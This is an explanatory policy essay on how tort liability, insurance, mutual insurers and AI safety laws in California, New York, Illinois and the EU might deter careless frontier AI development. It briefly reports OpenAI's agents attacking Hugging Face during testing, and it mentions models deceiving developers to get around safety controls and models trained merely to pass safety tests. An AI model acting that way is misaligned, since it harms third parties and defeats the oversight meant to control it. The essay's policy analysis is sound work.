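A developer facing $10 billion in damages for each small accident might find a way to prevent such accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. It could add a filter that blocks a model's visible failures but doesn't fix their cause. If the filter cut the chance of a small accident from 10% to 1%, the developer would save $900 million in expected damages. The public would face the same risk of catastrophe and would be less likely to be warned of it by a small accident.

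In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, which summarizes the proposal, Weil accepted that this could happen. He replied that punitive damages should be available only to the extent that the cheapest effective precautions against the smaller accident would also have reduced the catastrophic risk. If the filter was the cheapest way to prevent an accident, that accident would bring little or no extra penalty, so the developer would gain little by suppressing it.

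This reply restores the incentive but makes the courts' task harder. They would have to work out which precautions were available, what they cost and how each would have affected a catastrophe that did not occur, relying mostly on evidence from the developer.

#### Could a court estimate the risk?

The award depends heavily on the estimated chance of a catastrophe. If that chance is 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the right award in the example falls to $1 billion. If it is 1 in 100, the award rises to $100 billion, which many developers could not pay. There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the chance, so two juries could reach very different figures after similar accidents.

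A regulator deciding how much safety to require faces the same uncertainty, so this objection alone does not favour regulation. But a regulator can announce a rule in advance, whereas punitive damages deter a developer only if the developer can roughly predict them when deciding how much care to take.

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argue that liability should mostly fill gaps until the government introduces proper regulation. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, arguing that liability directly addresses the central problem of frontier AI, its externalities. Weil's argument is convincing where courts can measure the risk and the developer can pay, but both conditions are in doubt.

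#### Would the law allow it?

Current US law would not support such awards. As *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* acknowledges, victims generally have to prove negligence, and courts can award punitive damages only in limited circumstances. The US Supreme Court also said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If an accident caused $5 million of harm, a $10 billion punitive award would be 2,000 times the compensation.

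Weil wants the law to impose strict liability and make punitive damages easier to award. He has said that most objections come from people who doubt the catastrophic risk or the plan's political prospects, not from people who accept the risk but dispute his reasoning.

Weil also concedes that liability is a weak tool if no smaller accidents come before the catastrophe, or if nobody is left to sue. The proposal could make smaller accidents harder to learn about, since a developer that hid one might avoid $10 billion in damages. It therefore needs a strong duty to report accidents, with a severe penalty for hiding them.

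Smaller developers might be unable to pay even the punitive damages. Weil's framework therefore requires liability insurance, with more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College's (2026) description of his February 2026 talk.

### How insurance could put a price on carelessness

Insurance turns a small chance of a huge payment into a regular premium. Suppose the law required every developer to carry $50 billion of cover for the accident in the first example. Leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit, a careful developer would pay $0.5 billion (1% of $50 billion) and a careless one $2.5 billion (5%). The $2 billion difference is the full expected cost of carelessness, even if the developer could pay only $20 billion after an accident. The developer also pays the premium before any accident, so it cannot escape the charge by going bankrupt afterwards.

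Insurers can do more than set prices. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that insurers would keep monitoring a developer because they would have to pay for the harm it caused, and could refuse cover until it fixed a fault. The article compares them with US car insurers, which fund an institute that rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians, who have no say in which car the driver buys.

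An insurer may also pay for research that no single developer would fund. Suppose a $100 million project would reduce expected claims by $30 million at each of five developers. No developer would pay for it alone, but an insurer that covered all five would save $150 million. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) argues that insurance can improve safety partly because insurers capture these shared benefits.

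Developers may not buy enough insurance voluntarily. If a company with $20 billion in assets bought $50 billion of cover, 60% of its premium would pay for losses that victims would otherwise bear. Shavell showed that a company with few assets compared with the harm it might cause may therefore prefer to buy no insurance, which is the main argument for making insurance compulsory.

### How insurance could make safety worse

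Compulsory insurance improves care only if insurers can tell who is careful. If they charge careful and careless developers the same premium, a fully insured developer pays nothing extra for being careless and loses even the $0.8 billion incentive it had without insurance. Economists call this moral hazard. In Shavell's model, a fully insured company takes no care if its insurer cannot observe its care.

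Shavell expected insurers to find equipment easier to check than behaviour. They can see whether a nuclear plant has installed a safety device, but not how well it trains its operators. An AI insurer could similarly confirm that a developer had bought monitoring software, but would find it harder to judge whether staff took the alerts seriously or stopped testing early to meet a release date.

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, also pointed out that buying insurance can weaken the incentive to be careful, because a person with $100,000 who pays $10,000 for insurance has only $90,000 left to lose. If insurers cannot observe how careful companies are, it may be better to allow only companies with a minimum amount of assets to operate, since that rule does not weaken the incentive. However, it would shut out smaller developers, including some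 whose work would do more good than harm.

Insurers also need data to set accurate premiums. They have plenty on car crashes but none on AI catastrophes, because none has happened. When several insurers compete without good data, the one that most underestimates the risk offers the lowest price and wins the contract. Because of this winner's curse, premiums are too low to deter carelessness and insurers have too little money to pay claims.

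Carpenter (2026) argues in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that insurers can estimate the cost of events that have not happened. The US government has for years required them to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. An agreed scenario would help insurers estimate how much a disaster would cost. It would help less with estimating how likely a disaster is, or how much a particular safety test would reduce that likelihood. Premiums must reflect both to reward care.

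Correlated losses are also hard to insure. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 business customers, each with a 1% chance each year of a $10 million claim. If their accidents are unrelated, the insurer pays about $100 million a year and rarely more than $200 million. If all the customers use the same AI model and a single flaw would harm them all at once, the insurer faces a 1% chance each year of paying $10 billion. The average cost is the same, but a $10 billion payout could bankrupt the insurer.

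### What insurers offered and excluded in 2025 and 2026

By October 2025, OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks with help from the insurance broker Aon, according to *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*. One person familiar with the policy said the true figure was much lower. At the premiums in the example, $300 million of cover would cost a careful developer $3 million and a careless one $15 million. The $12 million difference would hardly affect the decision of a developer that stands to gain at least $1 billion from being careless.

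Kevin Kalinich, Aon's head of cyber risk, said that insurers lacked the capacity to cover model providers fully. He said insurers could not afford a mistake by one provider that became "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

EconoFact reported that some AI companies considered insuring themselves by setting aside money from investors. This can help compensate victims, but no outside insurer inspects the company or charges it more for carelessness. Anthropic paid part of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors from its own funds. Although copyright claims are not accidents, the settlement shows that an ordinary lawsuit can exceed the available insurance.

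In an October 2026 filing, Anthropic warned prospective investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from advanced AI (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). It said that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026) and that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe incident (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026).

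The warning shows that Anthropic, a leading developer, does not count on insurance to pay for a catastrophe. It does not show how likely Anthropic thinks one is, because companies list every conceivable danger in such filings, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits. In the same filing, Anthropic warned that delaying a model for more safety testing could harm its competitive position.

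Insurers were also withdrawing cover from businesses that use AI. In July 2026, they were preparing to exclude AI risks (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). In September, most insurers' policies still did not mention AI, which left customers unsure whether they had cover (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). By November, exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies (Lucas, 2026, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*).

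Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over the new exclusions. Many ordinary business tasks now involve AI, so an insurer and its customer can easily disagree about whether a loss came from AI or from the person who used it.

A policy that excludes AI is not always worse for safety than one that does not mention it. An insurer that covers AI by accident has not priced the risk, so a careless customer pays no more than a careful one. When general policies exclude AI, customers may buy separate AI cover from an insurer that has a reason to inspect their systems. Trout reported in January 2026 that a few specialist insurers and many start-ups were entering this market. Businesses without such cover bear the losses themselves and may press developers for safer models or a promise to pay for those losses.

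According to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026), Anthropic has already agreed to cover other parties' losses with no upper limit. Such promises, called indemnities, give a developer a direct reason to prevent losses, but they also concentrate the losses in one company, which may be unable to pay if many parties claim at once.

In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper for the Washington think tank CSIS, Allen (2026) calls for government measures to build an AI insurance market. Semafor has compared the present shortage of AI insurance with the early years of cyber insurance, when insurers lacked data and suffered large losses. They later raised premiums, narrowed their cover and used better risk models. Insurance for frequent AI accidents could develop in the same way. The comparison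 is less helpful for catastrophes, because insurers cannot wait for several of them to happen before improving their prices.

### The nuclear precedent

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s. Companies wanted to build reactors, but an accident could have cost more than they or their insurers could pay. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act. Under the system that developed from it, each operator must buy the maximum private insurance available. American Nuclear Insurers, which pools the money of many insurance companies, provides it.

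If an accident exceeds that cover, every reactor operator must help pay, including those that had nothing to do with the accident. The law caps the industry's liability at the combined total, which *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes as the maximum insurance available to the industry. Congress would have to decide how to pay for any greater harm.

Reddy argues in a newsletter post on AI insurance that these shared bills gave operators a stake in each other's safety and helped motivate the industry's own inspection body. American Nuclear Insurers also sent engineers to help prevent losses.

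Making companies share the cost of a rival's accident gives them a reason to watch one another, but this improves safety only if they also have the power to make a careless rival change. Sharing the cost does not by itself make companies more careful, because each must contribute after a rival's accident however careful it has been.

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) recommends a similar system for frontier AI. Developers would be strictly liable for events that caused catastrophic losses or easily could have, and they would have to insure against that liability. Including near misses would let insurers learn from them before a catastrophe happens. Trout expects insurers to study how accidents could happen, monitor developers, advise them on prevention and lobby for stricter regulation.

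The liability would also be exclusive and limited. Exclusive liability means that victims claim only from the developer, so they avoid a dispute over which company in a long chain was responsible. But it also gives businesses that use the model less reason to be careful. Limited liability makes the risk insurable, but it legally caps what a developer can lose, much as bankruptcy already does. A developer with a $20 billion cap has the same reason to ignore larger harms as one with only $20 billion in assets, unless its insurer or a regulator demands more care.

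Nuclear power is easier to insure than AI because a reactor stays in one place, needs a licence and releases radiation that inspectors can measure if something goes wrong. Copies of an AI model can run in many countries, and people may disagree about whether the model or its user caused the harm. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident" and how much cover incidents of different severity should receive. US electricity companies also mostly served separate regions when this system took shape, so they did not lose customers to a rival when they shut down a plant for safety, whereas a frontier AI developer that delays a model can lose customers within weeks.

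### A mutual insurer owned by frontier developers

In September 2026, Trout, Kvist and Dattani proposed in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* that frontier developers form a mutual insurer, an insurance company owned by its customers. The insurer would enforce safety standards, arrange for members to review each other's incidents and pool money for safety research. They argue that ordinary lawsuits are too slow and that most end in settlements negotiated by lawyers, with no expert investigation of what went wrong.

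In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist cite the Philadelphia Contributionship, a fire insurance mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in 1752, as an early example of using insurance to reduce risk. Householders in the crowded wooden city did not bear the full cost of fires that spread to their neighbours. The mutual taught people about fire prevention, improved firefighting equipment and encouraged householders to build in brick.

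A mutual could help with two of the problems that outside insurers face. Its members understand frontier models better than an ordinary insurer does. *Investigating an insurance for AI startup*, a forum post about a possible business, called frontier developers bad insurance customers because they know much more about their risks than an insurer could. Members could also pool their money. Four developers contributing $20 billion each would have $80 billion, enough to cover the $50 billion accident in the example.

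Pooling the money could still weaken deterrence. If the four shared every loss equally, one member's carelessness would add $0.5 billion to its own expected costs, less than the $0.8 billion it would bear alone. It would also add $1.5 billion in total to the expected costs of the other three, giving them a strong reason to prevent the carelessness. To restore the full incentive, the mutual would have to detect carelessness and charge the careless member the whole $2 billion.

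A mutual that charged everyone the same would also struggle to keep its careful members. With two careful and two careless developers, each would pay $1.5 billion, although each careful one adds only $0.5 billion to expected losses. The careful developers would save money by leaving, and the careless ones would then pay more.

The companies that the mutual was supposed to discipline would also own it. They might agree on lax standards, since each would benefit from lenient inspections of its own work. They might also set terms that kept new competitors out, and sharing information with each other would raise antitrust questions. Outside directors, or outside insurers with their own money at risk, could make lax standards less likely.

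A law requiring insurance would give the mutual much more power. A developer that disliked an inspection could leave a voluntary mutual and continue releasing models. If it needed cover to release them, losing its membership could hurt it far more than a higher premium would. An earlier paper by Trout, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), favours such a requirement for catastrophic risks, but would not let a developer meet it through an insurer that the developer alone owned, because a company that insures itself has no outside insurer to satisfy.

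Trout, Kvist and Dattani work at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which develops insurance for AI, so they have a commercial interest in a larger market. Their proposal may still be right, but nobody has yet tested whether rival AI developers would police one another.

Even a strict mutual would have a reason to prevent losses only up to the amount it might have to pay. With $80 billion, it would take into account only 8% of the harm from a $1 trillion catastrophe. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that catastrophe cover may need to combine several tools, including a developer mutual, special liability rules, government support and catastrophe bonds.

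Investors in a catastrophe bond put up money in advance and earn interest, but lose the money if a specified disaster occurs. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) argues that such bonds could pay for losses that ordinary insurance can't cover and push developers towards stricter standards. On a $10 billion bond, investors would expect to lose $100 million a year if the annual chance of disaster were 1%, and $500 million if it were 5%. A developer that persuaded investors its risk was 1% rather than 5% could therefore save about $400 million a year in interest. For this to reward safety, investors, like insurers, would have to be able to tell careful developers from careless ones.

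Weil's punitive damages could bring more of the catastrophic risk within what a mutual can pay, because $80 billion would cover several awards of $10 billion. The mutual would then have a reason to prevent the smaller accidents and the dangerous conduct behind them. But some US states, including California and New York, do not let companies insure against punitive damages. These rules keep the penalty on the company that misbehaved, but they also prevent an insurer from charging for the risk in advance. A legislature that adopted both punitive damages and a mutual would have to change these rules or create a separate charge that insurers could cover.

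## What do AI safety laws require of developers, and do their penalties bite?

Courts and insurers make developers pay for carelessness, while a safety law can set rules for all developers before anyone is harmed. Suppose a safety test delays each new model by a month. A developer that runs the test alone falls a month behind its rivals. If a law makes every developer run it, they all release a month later and stay in the same order.

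A common rule also gives a careful company more reason to trust its rivals, but only if the company expects the state to enforce the rule. If rivals can skip the test without being punished, a company that obeys the law still falls a month behind.

### Four levels of obligation

The lightest kind of safety law requires disclosure. A developer must publish information such as its safety plans or test results, but it can do very little about safety as long as it says so. A stricter law also requires the developer to follow its published plan. An audit requirement adds an outsider who checks whether the developer did so. Under an approval requirement, a developer cannot release a model until a regulator or an authorised tester has found it safe enough, as with aircraft and medicines.

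Rules that require disclosure, safety plans or audits can all let the developer decide how safe its models must be. A company that promised little could pass even a flawless audit of whether it kept its promises. Approval requirements take that decision away from the company, but neither the European Union nor any American state yet has them for frontier models.

| Law | Disclosure | Following a safety plan | Outside checks | Approval before release |
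|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Since 2026 | Since 2026 | Not required | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | From 2027 | From 2027 | Not required | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | From 2027 | From 2028 | Annual audit from 2028 | No |
| EU, AI Act | Since 2025 | For companies that sign the Code of Practice | Usually, for companies that sign the Code | No, but regulators can order a withdrawal |

### California's SB 53

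The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026, and New York and Illinois modelled their laws on it. The California law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (a hundred trillion trillion), counting any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

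A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it recognises dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects its models from theft. It must publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, every three months unless it specifies another reasonable schedule. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

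The law covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The suicides behind the chatbot lawsuits fall outside this definition.

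Because a large developer must comply with its own framework, rivals should have more reason to trust its published promises than voluntary ones. But the developer writes the framework and can change it. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, so a company that was falling behind could weaken its framework first and explain the change weeks later. In 2026, when SB 53 was already in force, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development, and nothing in the law prevented it.

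Only the state's Attorney General can enforce these duties, by suing for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

The penalty applies only to large frontier developers. A start-up that has raised billions but sold little must still publish basic information about its models, report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the law sets no fine if it fails to do so. A careful developer therefore has less assurance that the start-up will comply than that an established rival will, even if their models are equally powerful.

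### What SB 53 missed in its first year

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law's definitions help explain why. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a cyberattack counts only if a catastrophic risk has materialised, which in effect means more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. Cases where a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

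Legislators deliberately narrowed these definitions. The Assembly's analysis lists an amendment that limited some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm. The amendment spares developers from reporting every odd laboratory result, but it also excludes near misses, which could warn the state in time to act.

The public does not yet know how many incidents developers have reported, because the reports are confidential and the Office of Emergency Services is not due to publish its first anonymised summary until January 2027. Confidentiality may make companies more candid with the state, but it does little to build trust among developers, because they cannot use a rival's report to judge how careful that rival is.

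Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend the reasoning behind SB 53 in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They argue that regulating too early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting may leave the public exposed. In their view, a law that makes companies disclose what they know, and lets the state check it, produces evidence for better rules later. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

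By that standard, the Hugging Face attack exposed a serious gap, because a law meant to gather evidence did not require a report on one of the year's most informative incidents. Ziosi and colleagues accept that California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and that it needs stronger means of evaluating models. Several contributors to their report have since taken closely related jobs, including one at Anthropic and one at the office that receives the incident reports.

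Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, drew a harsher conclusion, telling Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom had made a mistake in 2024 by vetoing SB 1047, Wiener's stronger bill. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules that revived parts of SB 1047, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

### New York and Illinois

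New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it has no enforcement record yet. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought the act closer to California's law. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way.

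New York's law differs from California's mainly in who enforces it. New York is creating an enforcement office within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that this office can write its own rules, so New York may be able to close a gap like the one in California's incident reporting without waiting for its legislature. The state's Attorney General can also enforce some of the duties, according to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California*. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. As in California, an earlier version allowed higher penalties. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 set the maximums at $10 million and $30 million.

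Illinois adopted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. It covers the same developers as California's law and is the first state law to require annual independent audits, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. From January 2027, developers must register and protect whistleblowers, and a year later they must also publish a framework and hire an auditor, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Only the Attorney General can sue for violations, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the same maximum penalties as New York's, $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

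Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an auditor must have experience with people who understand the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor unredacted versions of everything it has published under the act, but may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises without taking notes. The auditor's report describes any material departures from the act's requirements, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

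Rivals learn more from an audit like this than from a developer's own account. But the auditor checks only whether the developer did what its framework promised. If the framework relies on a poor test for dangerous capabilities, the auditor may simply confirm that the developer ran that test. The developer also chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the following year.

From 2027, Illinois will bar large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts. This requirement resembles a licence, but the state does not assess the model before accepting the statement. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

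Davis Wright Tremaine's lawyers argue that the three states have created a national standard in practice, because frontier developers will operate in all of them. If so, a developer cannot escape the rules by moving its headquarters to Texas, and all the large American companies face roughly the same duties. The leading developers had already accepted most of these duties. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, found that the most demanding bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. The state laws may therefore do more to bring lagging developers up to existing industry practice than to improve that practice.

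### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers companies that put a general-purpose AI model on the European market, wherever they are based. They must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. (Open-source models are exempt from some of this.)

Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The act presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and regulators can add models trained with less computation case by case, as Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* explains. The act sets no minimum revenue, so a well-funded start-up with few sales has the same duties as OpenAI. The developer must assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect the model from theft, report serious incidents and test the model, including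 by trying to make it misbehave.

The duty to reduce risk under EU law is broader than any duty in the state laws. A developer in California satisfies the law by following its own framework, but the European Commission can find a developer's safeguards inadequate even if the developer has applied them faithfully.

The act gives little detail on how to meet these requirements. More detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to decide in advance what level of risk they would not accept, to give the Commission's AI Office a report on each model they release, and to bring in independent evaluators unless the model is as safe as one already assessed or they can't find anyone qualified. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and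 Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign still have to obey the act, but must show in another way that they do.

These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines for breaking them until August 2026. For models already on the market when the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only a few months, which is too short a time to show how firmly it will use them.

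### Are the fines large enough?

The EU's maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% figure is higher once turnover passes €500 million, so the maximum for every leading developer rises with its turnover. The state maximums are fixed sums.

| Law | Maximum fine | For a developer with $50 billion in annual turnover |
|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation | 0.002% of turnover |
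| New York and Illinois | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 0.002%, then 0.006% |
| EU | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher | 3%, or $1.5 billion |

For a company with $10 billion in quarterly revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.01% of that revenue. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than eleven minutes.

Whether a fine deters a developer depends more on what the developer gains by breaking the rule than on its revenue. In the earlier liability example, skipping a safety test saved a developer $540 million. A $1 million fine, even if it were certain, would take away about 0.2% of that. California would have to prove at least 540 separate violations to remove the whole gain, and SB 53 doesn't say whether a developer that ignores its framework for six months has committed one violation or many. A $1.5 billion European fine would be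 enough to deter the developer if it thought it had more than a 36% chance of paying it.

Small fines can still be enough to enforce rules that are easy to follow. Publishing a framework or filing an incident report takes some staff time, and few large companies would want a public lawsuit over a missing document. Fines are less likely to make a developer follow its framework when that requires an expensive delay. The developer then has the most to gain by breaking its promise, but California can still fine it no more than $1 million.

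The Commission is unlikely to impose the maximum for an ordinary breach, since it must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. Data protection fines give some idea of how European regulators use similar powers. In 2023 Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States, which was about 1% of Meta's turnover, against a maximum of 4%. European fines can be big enough to matter, but this one came almost three years after the inquiry began.

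### What gives a rule force besides fines?

The Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If a model earns $10 billion a year, a month off the market costs about $830 million in revenue, not counting sales lost to customers who leave for good. A company that cuts safety work to get ahead keeps the time it gained if it is only fined, but loses some of it if it has to withdraw the model. Withdrawal also protects the public while the model is off the market.

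California has no such power under SB 53. In November 2026, Newsom's administration recommended one, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026). The plan also recommends safety standards set by the state instead of the companies, and independent testing during training, development and deployment. It would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

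Bans on false statements give disclosure rules some force. Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models. A large developer also may not mislead anyone about whether it follows its framework. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt, so an honest mistake about a model's abilities is not a violation. Claiming to have run a test that never took place would be a violation.

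The fine for lying is also capped at $1 million. Other laws may pose a larger threat, because SB 53 leaves existing legal remedies in place. If the Attorney General proved that a developer had lied about its safeguards, investors who relied on the lie might sue, and accident victims could use the same facts to argue negligence. Their claims could be worth far more than the fine.

These penalties work only if someone discovers the violation, and employees are the most likely to do so. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing safety staff who report a violation or a serious danger to the authorities, or making them sign contracts that prevent such reports. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also let safety staff raise concerns anonymously, and must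 send those who do monthly updates on the investigation.

These protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who noticed that colleagues had skipped a test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Even so, if a developer ignores its framework, the employees it hired to apply it could report it. Rivals cannot check for themselves whether the developer follows its framework, but they know that someone there can report a breach with some legal protection.

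### Should governments approve models before release?

Requiring approval before release differs from imposing a fine because a developer that skips the required test cannot sell its model. Amodei called for such a system in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. He explains that Anthropic earlier supported transparency laws because nobody knew what form the risks would take, and premature rules might have burdened companies while missing the real dangers. He thinks the cybersecurity abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model have settled that question, and that governments should now treat frontier models more like aircraft, which the US Federal Aviation Administration must certify before they carry passengers.

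Under the proposal, a qualified third party would test every model above a certain level of training compute. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other dangers. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the release or reverse it. Developers would also have to protect their models from theft and promptly report incidents in the four areas.

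Amodei wants to limit the power to block models to these four risks and protect it against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic has reason to insist on this after its dispute with the Pentagon. An official who can block a model can use that power against a company the government dislikes, or go easy on one it likes, and the rule then no longer treats competitors alike.

The system would also depend heavily on how accurate the tests are. Suppose 1 in 20 new models is too dangerous to release, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 5% of the safe ones. About half the models it blocks will be safe. Wrongly blocking a safe model delays its developer but not the developer's rivals, so developers need a quick way to appeal. A test that is too lenient lets dangerous models reach the public with official approval. Developers would also have an incentive to train models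 to pass the test, whether or not this made the models safer.

Aviation regulation offers AI regulators both a model and a warning. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, which crashed twice, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Private testers who depend on AI developers for their income could be just as poor a check. But the agency also grounded the aircraft for 20 months after the second crash, at enormous cost to Boeing. No American state's frontier law yet lets the state suspend the use of an AI model in this way.

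Testing models before release comes too late to prevent some dangers. OpenAI was testing its agents when they attacked Hugging Face, so a rule about releases would not have prevented the attack. Developers also use their best models internally for months before selling them, partly to build the next generation. SB 53 requires large developers to plan for the risks of internal use. Amodei's proposal would add security standards and incident reports, but its power to block models would apply only to deployment.

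On 7 December 2026, California legislators introduced two bills to regulate AI companies. The first, AB 1, would station independent safety auditors inside the companies (PYMNTS, *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs*, 2026). *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that supports both bills, describes AB 1 as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and "actual enforcement". AB 1 would also lower SB 53's threshold to 10²⁵ operations, the same as in Europe, and treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk.

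The second bill, SB 27, would regulate the pace of development directly. It would cap the share of computing power that a developer can spend on AI research, set minimum spending on safety and security, and make developers wait before using a new model for AI research. The state could also limit how fast capabilities advance and adjust the limits over time. Gan's model of a three-company race suggests why a bill might limit speed as well as require safety spending. In the model, a common pace reduced the risk of catastrophe far more than extra safety research alone. But the model assumes that the common pace is the right one and that every company keeps to it, whereas California would have to choose the limits and measure whether companies obeyed them.

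California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, is co-sponsoring both bills, and some staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind have welcomed them. Neither is law, and a draft federal bill could override parts of them, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

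## When does regulation fail to change the race, or make it worse?

A safety rule can take up developers' time and money without making their models safer. It can also slow careful companies while their rivals escape it, which makes carelessness more profitable. Critics of AI regulation describe several ways this could happen, and most have precedents in other industries.

### Regulators who know less than developers

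A developer knows how it trained a model and what its own tests found, while a regulator sees mostly what the developer shows it. Officials may therefore underestimate a danger and let developers keep racing with official approval, or overestimate it and needlessly delay useful work. In Han and colleagues' race model, requiring care could help developers when the risk of disaster was high but hurt them when it was low, so a regulator that could not estimate the risk would not know whether to act.

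Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, point out that developers' knowledge is limited too. A model learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote, and people use it for tasks its developer never tested. They cite a 2024 count in which only 2% of AI research dealt with safety, so a regulator may need information that nobody has yet.

A regulator can fall behind the companies it supervises, as happened in aviation. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, government inspectors had repeatedly reported that the Federal Aviation Administration's oversight was inadequate, and Hadfield and Clark call that oversight grossly underfunded. An AI regulator would have to compete for experts with frontier developers, which pay high salaries.

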